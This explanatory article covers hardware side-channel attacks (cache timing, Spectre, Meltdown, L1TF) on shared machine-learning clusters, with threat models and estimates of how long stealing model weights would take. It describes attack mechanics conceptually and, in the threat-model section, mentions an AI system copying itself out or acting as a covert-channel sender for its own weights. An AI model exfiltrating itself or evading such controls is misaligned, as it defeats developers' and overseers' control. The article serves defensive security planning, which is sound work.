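# Can software stop hardware side channels in shared machine-learning clusters?

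## How programs on shared hardware leak data to each other

A side channel is a path by which a program's ordinary running reveals its secrets to an observer who breaks no access rule. The observer measures something the program gives off as it runs, such as heat, noise or power draw. An attacker who has only an account on the machine can measure how long operations take. Cryptographers have published timing attacks since 1996, and for two decades the attacks mostly concerned them. Google engineers Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Spectre is here to stay* that the attacks threatened encryption code and a few other programs that compute heavily on sensitive data, and that programmers could harden those programs one at a time.

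Each server in a shared machine-learning cluster has CPUs and several graphics processors (GPUs). The servers run programs for several tenants, which are customers or teams that share hardware with others they do not trust. The operating system gives each program its own memory and blocks access to other programs' memory. But the programs still share caches, predictors and memory buses, and what one program leaves in them changes how fast the next one runs.

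### Visible state and hidden state

A processor's instruction set architecture defines which instructions and registers exist, and what each instruction does to registers and memory. Everything it defines is architectural state, and a program can read its own share of that state. The microarchitecture is the way a particular chip implements the instruction set architecture. Microarchitectural state is the contents of caches, predictors and buffers, which programs cannot read directly but which change how fast they run. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) includes entries in the cache and in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB, a cache of recent translations from virtual to physical memory addresses), as well as how busy the arithmetic units are.

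Caches are the easiest case to follow. They keep copies of recently used data close to the processor, because main memory is slow. Each cache stores data in fixed-size pieces called lines, usually 64 or 128 bytes long. On a typical Intel chip, each core has two small caches to itself (L1 and L2), and all cores share a larger third one (L3).

Suppose a read takes about 40 clock cycles from L3 and about 300 from main memory, though real figures vary from chip to chip. A victim and an attacker run on different cores and use the same read-only library, which the operating system has loaded only once to save memory. The library contains a table of four entries, numbered 0 to 3, each on its own cache line. The victim looks up entry 2, and that number is the secret.

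1. The attacker evicts all four lines from the caches.
2. The victim runs and reads entry 2. The processor fetches that line from main memory and leaves a copy in L3.
3. The attacker reads all four entries and times each read. The results are 300, 300, 40 and 300 cycles.

The attacker now knows the secret without having read a byte of the victim's private memory. *PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three phases (prepare the cache, let the victim run, probe the cache) as the general pattern of cache attacks. The version above, Flush+Reload, depends on the shared library. Loading a separate copy for each tenant would stop it, but not Prime+Probe, in which the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long that data takes to read. A slow read means the victim's data pushed the attacker's out.

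In both cases, the leak reveals which addresses the victim accessed, not the contents of memory. A victim that reads the same addresses regardless of its secret leaks nothing about the secret this way, and neither does data that sits idle. Dense matrix multiplication comes close to this because it reads every weight in a fixed order, so cache timings would reveal a layer's dimensions much more readily than its weight values. Model weights would therefore be fairly safe if ordinary cache timing were the only threat, but speculative execution puts them at considerably more risk.

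### Work that the processor throws away

A value from main memory can take several hundred cycles to arrive. If the program's next step depends on that value, a fast processor avoids sitting idle by saving a checkpoint of its registers, predicting what the program will do from its past behavior, and carrying on. Running instructions on a guess, before the processor knows whether they are needed, is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the results if the guess was right; otherwise it restores the checkpoint and the program continues as if those instructions had never run. Running instructions that are later discarded is an example of transient execution, and a processor can run many of them before discarding them. In *Spectre Attacks*, the paper that introduced this family of attacks, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) still obtained a leak after placing 188 simple instructions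 between the wrong guess and the read that revealed the secret.

Restoring the checkpoint resets the registers but not the cache. The contract allows this, because a cached line is only a copy and the program computes the same results with or without it. But if a transient instruction reads a secret byte and the next one reads an address calculated from it, the second read leaves a cache line whose location depends on the secret. The attacker can find that line with the timing steps above and learn what the byte contains, whereas the earlier attack revealed only which table entry the victim used. This is a covert channel, which is the same kind of path as a side channel but is used on purpose by a sender inside the victim's domain to reach a receiver outside it.

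Canella and colleagues sort these attacks by what set off the transient execution, because that cause decides which defences can work.

In a Meltdown-type leak, the processor transiently uses data that an access check should have withheld. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found that Intel processors fetched a value while checking permission to read it, and let later instructions use the value before the failed check took effect. Operating systems then mapped the kernel's memory, and through it most or all physical memory, into every process's address space, and relied on the check to keep programs out. An unprivileged program could therefore read everyone's data, including the contents of other containers, at up to 503 KB per second with as few as 0.02% of bytes wrong. The attack failed on the AMD and ARM chips the team tried, though they said better-tuned code might succeed,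 and Canella and colleagues soon demonstrated a different Meltdown-type effect on AMD. Later Meltdown-type attacks, listed in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), take data from other internal buffers as well as from the cache. The flaw is in the chip, where a small change can fix it by passing later instructions a dummy value instead of the forbidden data.

Spectre v1 leaks data through a mispredicted conditional branch, such as a bounds check. Suppose a service holds an array of 16 items and accepts an item number from a client after checking that it is below 16. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then sends one so large that it points at a secret elsewhere in the service's memory. While the processor waits for the array's length to arrive, it executes the code after the check, reads the secret, and touches a cache line that depends on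 it. The check then fails, but the cache has already changed. The read bypasses the software's bounds check without violating any hardware permission, because the service is allowed to read its own memory. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 KB per second this way on a laptop, and observed the weakness on Intel, AMD and ARM designs. The attack needs suitable code in the victim, which the attacker can supply if the victim is a sandbox that runs the attacker's code.

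Spectre v2 leaks data through a mispredicted jump target that an attacker has influenced. Some jumps go to an address that the program computes as it runs, and the processor predicts the destination from a table of earlier jumps. Kocher and colleagues found that the processor matched table entries on only part of the address, regardless of which process had created them. An attacker could therefore train the predictor with jumps in its own process and make the victim transiently jump to a chosen place in the victim's code. In their Windows demonstration, the destination was a few bytes of a standard system library. The training worked from a second thread on the same core under simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two or more threads on one core at once, but they saw no effect across separate CPUs. Spectre v2 is harder for compilers to prevent than v1 because the processor can be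 sent straight past a safeguard placed in front of a dangerous instruction. Researchers were still publishing new v2 attacks in September 2026.

### Hidden states, and a clock to tell them apart

Mcilroy and colleagues give a mathematical argument that making the clock less precise cannot close the channel, even though all of these leaks end with a time measurement. The argument does not depend on any particular chip.

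One model of these leaks maps each observable hidden state of a machine to the visible state it stands for. For the machine to be correct, every visible state needs at least one hidden state behind it, but it can have many. For example, "x is 5 and line 2 is in the cache" and "x is 5 and line 2 is not in the cache" both stand for "x is 5". Optimisations rely on these extra hidden states, since a cache works by storing something that doesn't affect the program's results. The extra states can also store a secret. A program can touch a cache line or leave it alone depending on a secret bit, then erase every visible trace of the bit, and the hidden state will still hold it. Timing the next step recovers the bit, because the same step takes longer from one hidden state than from the other. The model is fully deterministic, so it needs neither random noise nor a defective processor to produce a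 channel.

A clock, in the model, is a counter that never strays more than a fixed amount from the true elapsed time. If $n$ is the number of steps the machine has taken, $C(n)$ the clock's reading and $r$ its average rate, then

$$|C(n) - rn| \le B$$

for some fixed $B$. Now let the two hidden states differ by a small time $\delta$. If the program sets up the same hidden state and runs the timed step $N$ times over, the difference grows to $N\delta$, while the clock's error stays within $B$. With enough repetitions the difference wins. In the authors' example, a read takes 3 cycles from L1 and 12 from L2, which at 3 GHz is a gap of 3 nanoseconds, and the program's clock ticks only every 1,000 nanoseconds. About 334 repetitions put a full tick between the two cases.

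They also consider a machine that tries to hide the time an optimisation saves by making the program wait it out later. Such a machine would gain nothing from the optimisation. They argue, but do not prove, that nearly every optimisation can be amplified. The argument is a good one because an optimisation that stopped working after some number of repetitions would barely help a long-running program, so designers build the kind that keeps working.

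Chrome at one point coarsened its clock to 100 microseconds, about a thousand times longer than a cache miss. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) sketches a workaround in which each secret bit affects about a thousand cache lines instead of one, making the total delay long enough to measure. Mcilroy and colleagues leaked over 1 KB per second from C++ with the processor's cycle counter, and over 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a low-resolution timer. This hundredfold difference is only a rough guide to the effect of a coarser clock, because the languages also differed. At 10 bytes per second, copying a model file of several hundred gigabytes is impractical, but leaking a 32-byte key that decrypts the file takes about three seconds.

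Repeating an attack to build up a measurable timing difference is difficult in practice. *Hacky Racers* (2022) notes that repeating a whole attack can cancel out that difference, and describes an alternative that extracts the secret once and then stretches the resulting delay. Averaging many readings does not help if the difference always falls within the same clock tick, as Hornetz and colleagues explain, because every reading is then the same. The difference is also harder to amplify when the victim answers only a few requests. A coarse clock, especially together with a limit on requests, therefore makes the attack slower and harder but leaves the channel open.

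Removing the clock does not stop timing attacks either. An attacker can build a clock from a second thread that counts continuously in shared memory, as both the Chrome engineers and Kocher's team did. Hornetz and colleagues compared timings without a counter. One thread performs the operation under test while another performs a reference operation, and each then writes its own mark to the same memory word. The remaining mark shows which thread finished last. With a calibrated delay added to one thread, this method distinguished cached from uncached data on all 38 CPUs they tested, across four instruction sets. It requires two parallel threads and memory they share, and any tenant who can run ordinary programs on a cluster has both.

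### What the Google result covers

Mcilroy and colleagues combine amplification and speculative execution in what they call a universal read gadget, a procedure that takes an address and returns the contents of memory there, while passing all of its programming language's safety checks. They claim that one can write such a procedure in most languages that offer a timer, on most processors of 2019, and they built working examples for the browser's own languages. They conclude that speculative vulnerabilities "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" and that no comprehensive software mitigation is known.

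The 2019 paper "Spectre is here to stay" explicitly limits its analysis to attacks within one process. Its conclusion therefore concerns secrets kept from untrusted code in the same address space, not software defences in general, though the title is easy to misread that way. Its authors responded to the problem by moving Chrome to process isolation, in which the operating system puts mutually distrustful code into separate address spaces and the hardware enforces the boundary. Meltdown and Spectre v2 both crossed that boundary, and the paper leaves open whether it can be made secure. The paper's evidence does not include any GPU.

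### A GPU in outline

A GPU for machine learning consists of many compute units (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors), each with its own registers and a small fast memory, and each able to keep many threads in progress. All the compute units share an L2 cache, which sits between them and the GPU's own main memory. That memory holds the weights while a model runs. The GPU does not run an operating system for its users. A program on the host CPU sends requests to the driver, the vendor's software that controls the device. The basic request is a kernel launch, which tells the GPU to run a function across thousands of threads. (This "kernel" is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) The GPU then distributes the threads among its compute units.

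When a thread has to wait for memory, a GPU mostly switches to another thread, whereas a CPU would execute instructions speculatively. Spectre and Meltdown therefore mainly affect the host. They still matter for protecting weights because the driver runs on the host and weights usually pass through host memory on their way to the GPU. On the GPU itself, the leaks to look for come from contention. Two tenants sharing a GPU compete for the L2 cache and the path to memory unless the operator has partitioned the device, for example with MIG (Multi-Instance GPU), which gives each instance its own compute units, cache slices and memory.

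### Where a fix can go

A leak can be fixed at one of five layers, which range from easiest to hardest to change.

1. The application. Its programmers can write it so that neither the addresses it reads nor the time it takes depends on a secret.
2. The compiler. It can insert barriers that stop speculation, or arithmetic that forces an out-of-range index back into range even on a wrong guess. Every affected program then needs recompiling.
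3. The operating system or the driver. This layer, which here includes the software that runs virtual machines, decides what memory each program has mapped, which programs run side by side, and what the machine clears between them.
4. Microcode, the vendor-supplied code inside the processor that can be updated without replacing the chip. Intel used an update of this kind to stop two threads on one core from sharing jump predictions.
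5. The silicon. Only a new chip can change how a cache is divided or when a permission check takes effect.

A fault in one layer of a system is often fixed in another. Meltdown is a fault in silicon, but the first remedy was an operating-system patch called KAISER. It removed nearly all of the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs, so there was almost no kernel memory left there for the faulty check to protect. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that KAISER stopped their attack, and that a few kernel locations had to stay mapped because the x86 design requires it.

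## Setting the threat model for a cluster that holds model weights

A threat model is a written statement of what an operator wants to protect, who might attack it, and what each attacker can already do. For side channels, it must also list the hardware that the attacker and victim share, because a program can only time hardware that it uses itself. One entry might read: "Another team's job, running without privileges on the same server, could recover the key that decrypts our weights while the loading program holds it in host memory. The two jobs share the L3 cache." An engineer can check a proposed fix against an entry this specific, but not against one as vague as "Attackers might steal the model through side channels."

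### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights usually top the list of assets to protect. They are the product of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Several smaller assets on the same servers are valuable in themselves or can help an attacker get the weights.

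| Asset | Assumed size | Where it is while the job runs | What a thief also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | GPU memory; host memory during loading | Hardware to run them |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 50 MB | GPU memory, often host memory too | The base model |
| Key that decrypts the weights | 32 bytes | Host memory or a key store, during decryption | The encrypted file |
| Credentials | Tens of bytes to a few KB | Host memory, configuration files | A network path to the service that accepts them |
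| Architecture | A few KB | Program code; partly visible in timing | The weights, or the money to train new ones |
| Prompts and answers | A few KB each | Host and GPU memory, while the request lasts | Nothing |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to specialise a finished model without changing its original weights. The sizes are round figures for the arithmetic below, and operators should substitute their own.

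Of these assets, the architecture is the easiest to learn through side channels. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys such attacks, including Leaky DNN, which recovered layer dimensions from the delays when a shared GPU switches between processes. RAND leaves architecture out of its scope, partly because many staff need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights describes the same difficulty with research know-how in general. Closing a timing leak may therefore do little to keep an architecture secret.

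Each copy of the weights needs its own entry in the threat model. RAND lists forgotten copies, such as leftover training checkpoints, as a separate attack route. Outsiders have described in general terms where AI laboratories keep their weights. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works on security for AI data centres, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected laboratories to move them back into data centres. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware that serves their models, though the laboratories may see it differently.

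Jain and colleagues also distinguish training from serving. During training, the weights change continually and stay on a few closely managed clusters. During serving, the developer copies the finished model to many machines, often in other companies' data centres, and the weights stay in GPU memory for long periods. An attacker who needs months therefore has enough time only during serving.

### Six attackers

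An attacker who can only run an unprivileged process from an ordinary account on the machine can still carry out cache-timing and Spectre attacks, provided the victim runs on the same processor.

A hostile guest is a virtual machine that another customer rents on the same server. That customer controls the guest's whole operating system, so they can use privileged instructions and arrange the guest's memory to suit an attack, which an ordinary process cannot do.

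Jain and colleagues add attackers on neighbouring machines. They cite the TunnelS attack, in which a host with modified drivers copied the contents of GPU memory during idle moments on PCIe (the link between a host and its GPUs) without running any code on the victim's host. They also list another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink network, but claim only "potential visibility" into neighbours' memory. Copying memory directly is not a side channel, so it is not limited by a side channel's low speed. These routes need separate entries in the threat model because the operator closes them by restricting who can reach the memory, and hiding timing differences would not help.

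A malicious program inside the victim's own job can already read the weights, and if the operator has blocked the network, a covert channel can give it a way to send them out. Such a program can arrive in an ordinary software update. RAND recounts how attackers replaced one component of the pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The model itself could also be the sender. The Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classifies an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, although this version has no measures specific to that threat.

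A system administrator or other insider at the operator can normally read host memory directly and does not need a side channel. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the workload's memory, but the administrator still decides what runs beside the victim and when, and so is very well placed to measure timing. An operator that relies on confidential computing should therefore include side-channel attacks by its own administrators in the threat model, even if the cluster has only one tenant.

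An attacker with physical access can attach probes to the hardware. Mohammadi and colleagues cite BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs, and Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network from recorded PCIe traffic alone. Other researchers have used probes to attack encrypted memory. Changing the scheduler or the driver does little against these attacks, so the operator has to rely on guards, shielding and tamper-resistant hardware.

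### Four ways to house the job

How many of these attackers can reach the job depends on how the operator obtains the hardware.

| Attacker | Own cluster | Rented whole servers | Whole GPUs on a shared server | Slice of one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged process | Other teams' jobs, if the scheduler mixes them on one server | The customer's own jobs only | Other tenants' jobs, if only containers separate tenants | The same, and on the same GPU |
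| Hostile guest machine | Only if teams get virtual machines | None on the same server | On the same CPU and host memory | On the same CPU, host memory and GPU |
| Neighbouring machine or GPU | Other teams' hardware on the same network | Other tenants' hardware on the same network | Other tenants' hardware on the same network | Other tenants' hardware on the same network |
| Malicious program in the job | Possible; other teams' jobs may listen | Possible; no other tenant on the server to listen | Possible; a neighbour can listen through the host | Possible; a neighbour can listen through the host or the GPU |
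| Insider | The operator's staff | The provider's staff | The provider's staff | The provider's staff |
| Physical access | Operator's staff, intruders | Provider's staff, intruders | Provider's staff, intruders | Provider's staff, intruders |

(Containers are a way of separating programs that all run on one operating-system kernel, so a tenant in a container counts as an unprivileged process here.)

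An organisation's own cluster is private only if its scheduler restricts who can run jobs on the servers that hold the weights. If any team can submit jobs there, an attacker who compromises one account can run unprivileged code on those servers.

Renting whole servers keeps other customers off the processor and its caches. But the provider still owns the network and the switches between GPUs, and Jain and colleagues point out that several tenants' traffic may cross the same switches. The provider's staff also become insiders, although the customer did not hire them.

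A tenant who rents four of a server's eight GPUs doesn't share those GPUs but still shares the host, where Spectre attacks threaten both the weights and the decryption key. A tenant who rents only part of a GPU faces the same risk on the host and may also leak data through the GPU's shared parts, depending on how the operator has divided the GPU.

### Where RAND draws the line on sharing

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND lists measures for each level as a guide for calibration, but says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

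For shared hardware, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. At SL2, an organisation may keep weights with a standard cloud provider as long as the weights stay on servers in encrypted form and the keys are in a key management system. At SL3, a device that stores weights or keys may not share a machine with less secure applications, and RAND rules out machines shared with other organisations. This excludes both a slice of a GPU and whole GPUs on a shared server. It also excludes an organisation's own cluster if less secure jobs run on the weight servers. A cluster that shares machines between companies therefore doesn't meet RAND's benchmark for stopping criminals, which is less demanding than its benchmarks for stopping states.

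SL4 adds confidential computing, hardware limits on how much data can leave, and protection against the simplest attacks on electromagnetic emissions. RAND calls for advanced measures against side channels, such as noise injection and time delays, only at SL5, along with constant inference time. An attacker who can repeat a measurement can average out random noise, so noise mainly slows the attack. Constant inference time removes the information from the response time, but it doesn't remove traces in a cache.

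RAND relies on the judgement of the 32 experts it interviewed, and it singles out side channels as one of two attack routes on which their opinions varied widely. The experts also disagreed about the higher levels in general. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The ban on shared machines at SL3 is best read as a cautious rule from experienced people, as nobody has measured how much theft it prevents.

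Later work has concentrated on the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, published its draft standard a year later. Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, whose methods include side channels. Their central idea is the Weight Enclave, a group of machines inside one building that have direct access to the weights and no connection to outside networks. Accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) in the enclave run only code that the organisation has tested and signed, and they keep their keys in a store that the host cannot read. In the terms of the table above, this design removes any other tenant who could do the timing and makes it much harder to get a malicious program into the job.

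Much of that hardware is not yet on sale. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking still depend on protections in the CPU. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes further in the same direction, proposing purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data travel only one way. The less demanding levels are getting some attention too. The agenda of a July workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centre security. For now, operators have drafts and benchmarks to work from.

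### How long a leak takes

An attacker's time on the machine is limited, so a threat model should include an estimate of how long each theft would take. For an asset of $S$ bytes,

$$t = \frac{k\,(L + S)}{m\,r}$$

where $r$ is the speed of one channel, $m$ the number of channels running in parallel, $L$ the number of other bytes that the attacker has to read before finding the asset, and $k$ the number of times the attacker reads everything to correct errors. The table below takes the simplest case, with one channel, no search and no errors.

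| Channel | Speed | 32-byte key | 50 MB adapter | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TONTOU, an attack on the host's branch prediction | 5.47 bytes/s | 6 seconds | 106 days | 5,800 years |
| PAGE404, a covert channel between tenants of one GPU | 8,500 bits/s | 0.03 seconds | 13 hours | 30 years |
| Meltdown, on an unpatched Intel processor | 503 KB/s | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 100 seconds | 23 days |

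The PAGE404 figures apply only if there is a sender inside the victim. Operating systems have long had a patch for Meltdown, so its figures are historical, but they show how much the reassuring entries depend on the channel staying slow. Processors with the Meltdown flaw were on sale for years before anyone published it, and an operator who relied on the size of the weights for protection during that time would have been wrong by a factor of many thousands.

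At 5.47 bytes per second, reading through 1 GB of memory to find a key takes almost six years. If the attacker can narrow the search to 1 MB, it takes about two days, and for a single 4 KB page it takes 12 minutes. The six-second figure in the table therefore applies only if the attacker already knows where the key is. Weights are easier to find, because serving software puts them in large contiguous blocks. But they pass through host memory mainly during loading, which takes minutes, while a host-side attack needs centuries to read them. The attack has more time only if the operating system keeps the file cached. A covert-channel sender doesn't need to search, because it runs inside the job and can look the data up.

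Suppose a side channel misreads each bit with 1% probability. A 256-bit key then has two or three wrong bits on average. If the attacker has data encrypted with that key to test against, an ordinary computer can quickly try all of the roughly 2.8 million ways to change up to three bits. In 1 TB of weights, the same error rate produces 80 billion wrong bits. Reading everything three times and taking the majority value for each bit triples the time and still leaves over 2 billion wrong bits, if the errors are independent. Some of those hardly matter, but one wrong bit in a weight's exponent can change its value enormously.

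RAND advises operators to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. It also warns that in some architectures even a quarter of the weights might give dangerous capabilities. For a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight, a thief who did both would take only about 63 GB, which cuts PAGE404's 30 years to less than two.

**Parallel channels.** A popular model runs on many servers at once, and an attacker can read a different part of it from each. With 100 channels at PAGE404's speed, extracting the full terabyte takes 109 days, and the 63 GB version takes about a week. At TONTOU's speed, 100 channels still need more than three years for the 63 GB version. Placing 100 receivers beside the right victims would be difficult in most public clouds. Placing the senders is easier because every server in the deployment normally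 runs the same software, so one poisoned component puts a sender on all of them.

RAND and the Task Force both recommend limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's example is 400 KB per hour, at which 1 TB takes 285 years to get out. (RAND equates this rate with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 890.) PAGE404's channel is nearly ten times as fast as that limit, and its data never passes through the port where the limit is applied. A network limit therefore protects the weights only if nobody outside the protected group can share that group's hardware.

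The cap also has to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND suggests holding the total below 1% of the weights per year, but also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each of up to 50 researchers. Fifty full quotas come to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work at all and how much they hinder legitimate users.

### Whether small secrets are more exposed

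The table suggests that keys and adapters are in much more danger than the weights. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel because of their size, but that a side channel can still expose a key that decrypts them. The inference from the table mostly holds for keys. Searching for a key can take years, as the 1 GB example shows, but copying the whole terabyte of weights at the same speed would take a thousand times longer.

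A stolen key is useful only with the encrypted file, so the thief still has to get a terabyte out of the building by some other route. A limit on outgoing data is effective against this. If the attacker has already copied the encrypted file, replacing the key doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts that copy. The loading program can limit how long the key can be stolen by erasing it right after decrypting the weights. Better still, the key can stay in hardware that the host cannot read, as Thiergart and colleagues require.

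Many lists of secrets to protect should rank credentials above keys. Credentials are about as small as keys, and one for the storage system may deliver the weights already decrypted, so the thief doesn't also need a copy of the encrypted file. The operator can revoke a stolen credential quickly, but only after noticing the theft.

The inference is weaker for adapters. At TONTOU's speed, the attacker has to stay beside the victim for 106 days, and the owner may well have replaced the adapter by then. PAGE404's speed cuts this to a much more realistic thirteen hours, but requires a sender in the job. A stolen adapter is of little use without its base model, but if the base model is public, the adapter may be everything the owner has to protect, and the thief has the finished product. Limits on outgoing data don't protect adapters well either, since 50 MB can leave in just over five days at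 RAND's limit of 400 KB per hour. Thiergart and colleagues say that their own bandwidth limit assumes models much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that smaller models need other controls.

The comparison changes again when the attacker has a program inside the job. That program may never have access to the key if the hardware holds it, but it must be able to read the decrypted weights to run the model. In the 100-channel example, enough listeners could shorten the theft to months or even days. The size of the weights is poor protection against this attacker, so the operator has to keep either the malicious code or the listeners off the hardware.

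## Finding the lowest layer that can close a leak

After listing the attackers and the hardware they share, an operator needs to fix each leak at the easiest layer that can close it. The operator can find that layer by answering five questions.

1. Does the victim's own code create the leak? A program may look up a table entry chosen by a secret, or contain a bounds check that the processor can mispredict, as in Spectre v1. Its programmers or their compiler can then close the leak with software alone.
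2. Can the operating system put the secret out of the attacker's reach? If removing a memory mapping does it, software alone is again enough.
3. Does the attacker read something the victim left behind, or do both have to run at the same time?
4. If the victim left it behind, does the processor have an instruction that clears all of it? If so, the operating system can run that instruction whenever it switches between tenants. Older chips may first need new microcode to provide it.
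5. If both have to run at once, can software divide the resource between them? If it can't, the operator has to keep the tenants apart.

Separating tenants works against any leak between them because the attacker no longer runs on the victim's hardware. If an operator has to keep sharing a resource that software can neither clear nor divide, the remaining option is new chips.

The operator should ask the last three questions separately for each way of sharing, since the answers can differ. When two tenants take turns on a core, each leaves traces in the L1 cache that the other could observe, but the operating system can clear the cache between turns. If the same tenants run on the core's two SMT threads, they use the cache simultaneously, so clearing it would not help.

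### Meltdown

Meltdown reads memory that the attacker's page tables map but mark as forbidden. The operating system writes these tables, which record the physical address that each virtual address leads to. It can therefore stop the attack by leaving the secret out of them, as the KAISER patch does. Clearing a cache between programs would not stop Meltdown, because the processor fetches the secret during the attack itself. According to *Fallout* (2019), every major operating system adopted a defence based on KAISER. Linux's version is called kernel page-table isolation.

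*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) attributes the slowdown to calls into the kernel. The processor has to switch page tables on each call and again on return, and copying data between the program and the kernel also takes longer. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a program makes system calls. If we assume the extra work takes 200 nanoseconds per call, a program that makes 10,000 calls a second loses 0.2% of its time, and one that makes a million loses about 20%. A training job that mostly waits for its GPUs is probably near the lower figure, though the storage server that supplies its data may not be.

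### L1 Terminal Fault

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also called Foreshadow, is a Meltdown-type leak on older Intel processors. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018) explains that a processor normally walks the page tables to translate an address and signals a fault if the walk fails. On the affected chips, an entry marked invalid stops the walk, but the processor still looks in the L1 data cache for the physical address written in that entry. If the data is there, later instructions can transiently use it.

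On a machine running a single operating system, software alone can close this leak, because only the kernel writes page-table entries. Linux changes the address bits in its invalid entries so that they no longer point to real data, a technique the kernel documentation's *L1TF* page calls "PTE inversion".

Virtual machines are harder to protect because each guest writes its own page tables. The hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) normally confines guests with a second set of tables, which translate guest physical addresses into real ones. L1TF bypasses this translation, so a malicious guest can write any real address into an invalid page-table entry and read any data from that address that is in its core's L1 cache.

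*Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) explains that microcode cannot repair this leak. The only software measure that prevents the forbidden read itself is to turn off the extra set of tables, so that the hypervisor controls every entry the processor uses. That slows virtual machines too much for cloud providers to accept, so they try instead to keep sensitive data out of the cache when a guest runs.

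A hypervisor needs two measures to keep a guest from reading other software's data in the L1 data cache. It flushes the cache before returning to a guest, which removes left-over data. It also controls what runs on the core's other thread, either by turning SMT off or by core scheduling, which lets two virtual machines share a core only if they trust each other. With core scheduling, a guest can still run on one thread while the hypervisor runs on the other. Strict core scheduling prevents this by keeping the guest's thread idle until the hypervisor has finished.

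*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar et al.), a study of old processor flaws on public clouds, describes what a malicious guest can still read under each combination.

| | SMT on, no restriction | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling | SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flushing | Own, host's and other guests' data | Own, host's and other guests' data | Own, host's and other guests' data | Own, host's and other guests' data |
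| Conditional flushing | Own, host's and other guests' data | Own and host's data | Own data, and host data that developers judged harmless | Own data, and host data that developers judged harmless |
| Flushing at every return | Own, host's and other guests' data | Own and host's data | Own data only | Own data only |

To save time, conditional flushing, the Linux default, skips the flush when the hypervisor has run only code that developers have checked for sensitive data. On a 2013 Intel desktop processor, emptying the L1 data cache took under 0.5 microseconds, and refilling it took a program about 1.1 microseconds at worst. If flushing adds 1.6 microseconds to each return to the guest, a guest that calls the hypervisor 10,000 times a second would lose up to 1.6% of its time, and one that calls it 100,000 times a second would lose up to 16%. These are rough estimates, because the loss depends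 on how much of the cache the guest was using. Hertogh and colleagues call the overhead of turning off SMT significant and that of strict core scheduling major.

Linux also lets a program ask the kernel to flush the L1 data cache when switching away from that program. According to *L1D Flushing* in the Linux kernel documentation, this does not protect the program from another one running on the same core's second thread.

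### Microarchitectural Data Sampling

In 2019, several teams published attacks that Intel groups under the name Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS). These attacks leak data from small buffers that hold it on its way between a core and its caches. When a load goes wrong in certain ways, the processor may briefly supply it with old data from one of these buffers. *Fallout* shows that an ordinary program could use the buffer for writes to read data that the kernel had recently written. Removing the kernel from the program's page tables doesn't prevent this, because the buffer already holds a copy of the data.

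The processors had no instruction for clearing the buffers until an Intel microcode update made VERW, an old and little-used instruction, also overwrite them. Operating systems now run VERW before returning from the kernel to a program, so the slowdown again grows with the number of system calls. As with L1TF, clearing doesn't stop an attacker on the core's other thread, so tenants who distrust each other still need SMT turned off or core scheduling.

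### The repair in later chips

Intel announced in 2018 that future processors would resist Meltdown and L1TF in hardware. A repaired chip sets a flag named RDCL_NO so that the operating system can drop the slower software defences. *Fallout* shows that Meltdown-resistant processors could still leak data, because the repair did not cover the write buffer. An operator should therefore remove each software defence only when the chip has a repair for that particular leak.

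Linux reports the status of each leak in a file. The file for L1TF, `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/l1tf`, reads "Not affected" on a repaired chip. Otherwise it lists the active defences, including the SMT and flushing settings on a host that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor can misreport the processor model, so a tenant inside a virtual machine can't fully trust this file and has to get the status from whoever runs the host.

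### Rain: an old leak with a new partner

In August 2025, Hertogh and colleagues disclosed L1TF Reloaded, an attack from a project named Rain. It combined L1TF with a weak form of Spectre to steal a key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud, seven years after cloud providers deployed defences against L1TF.

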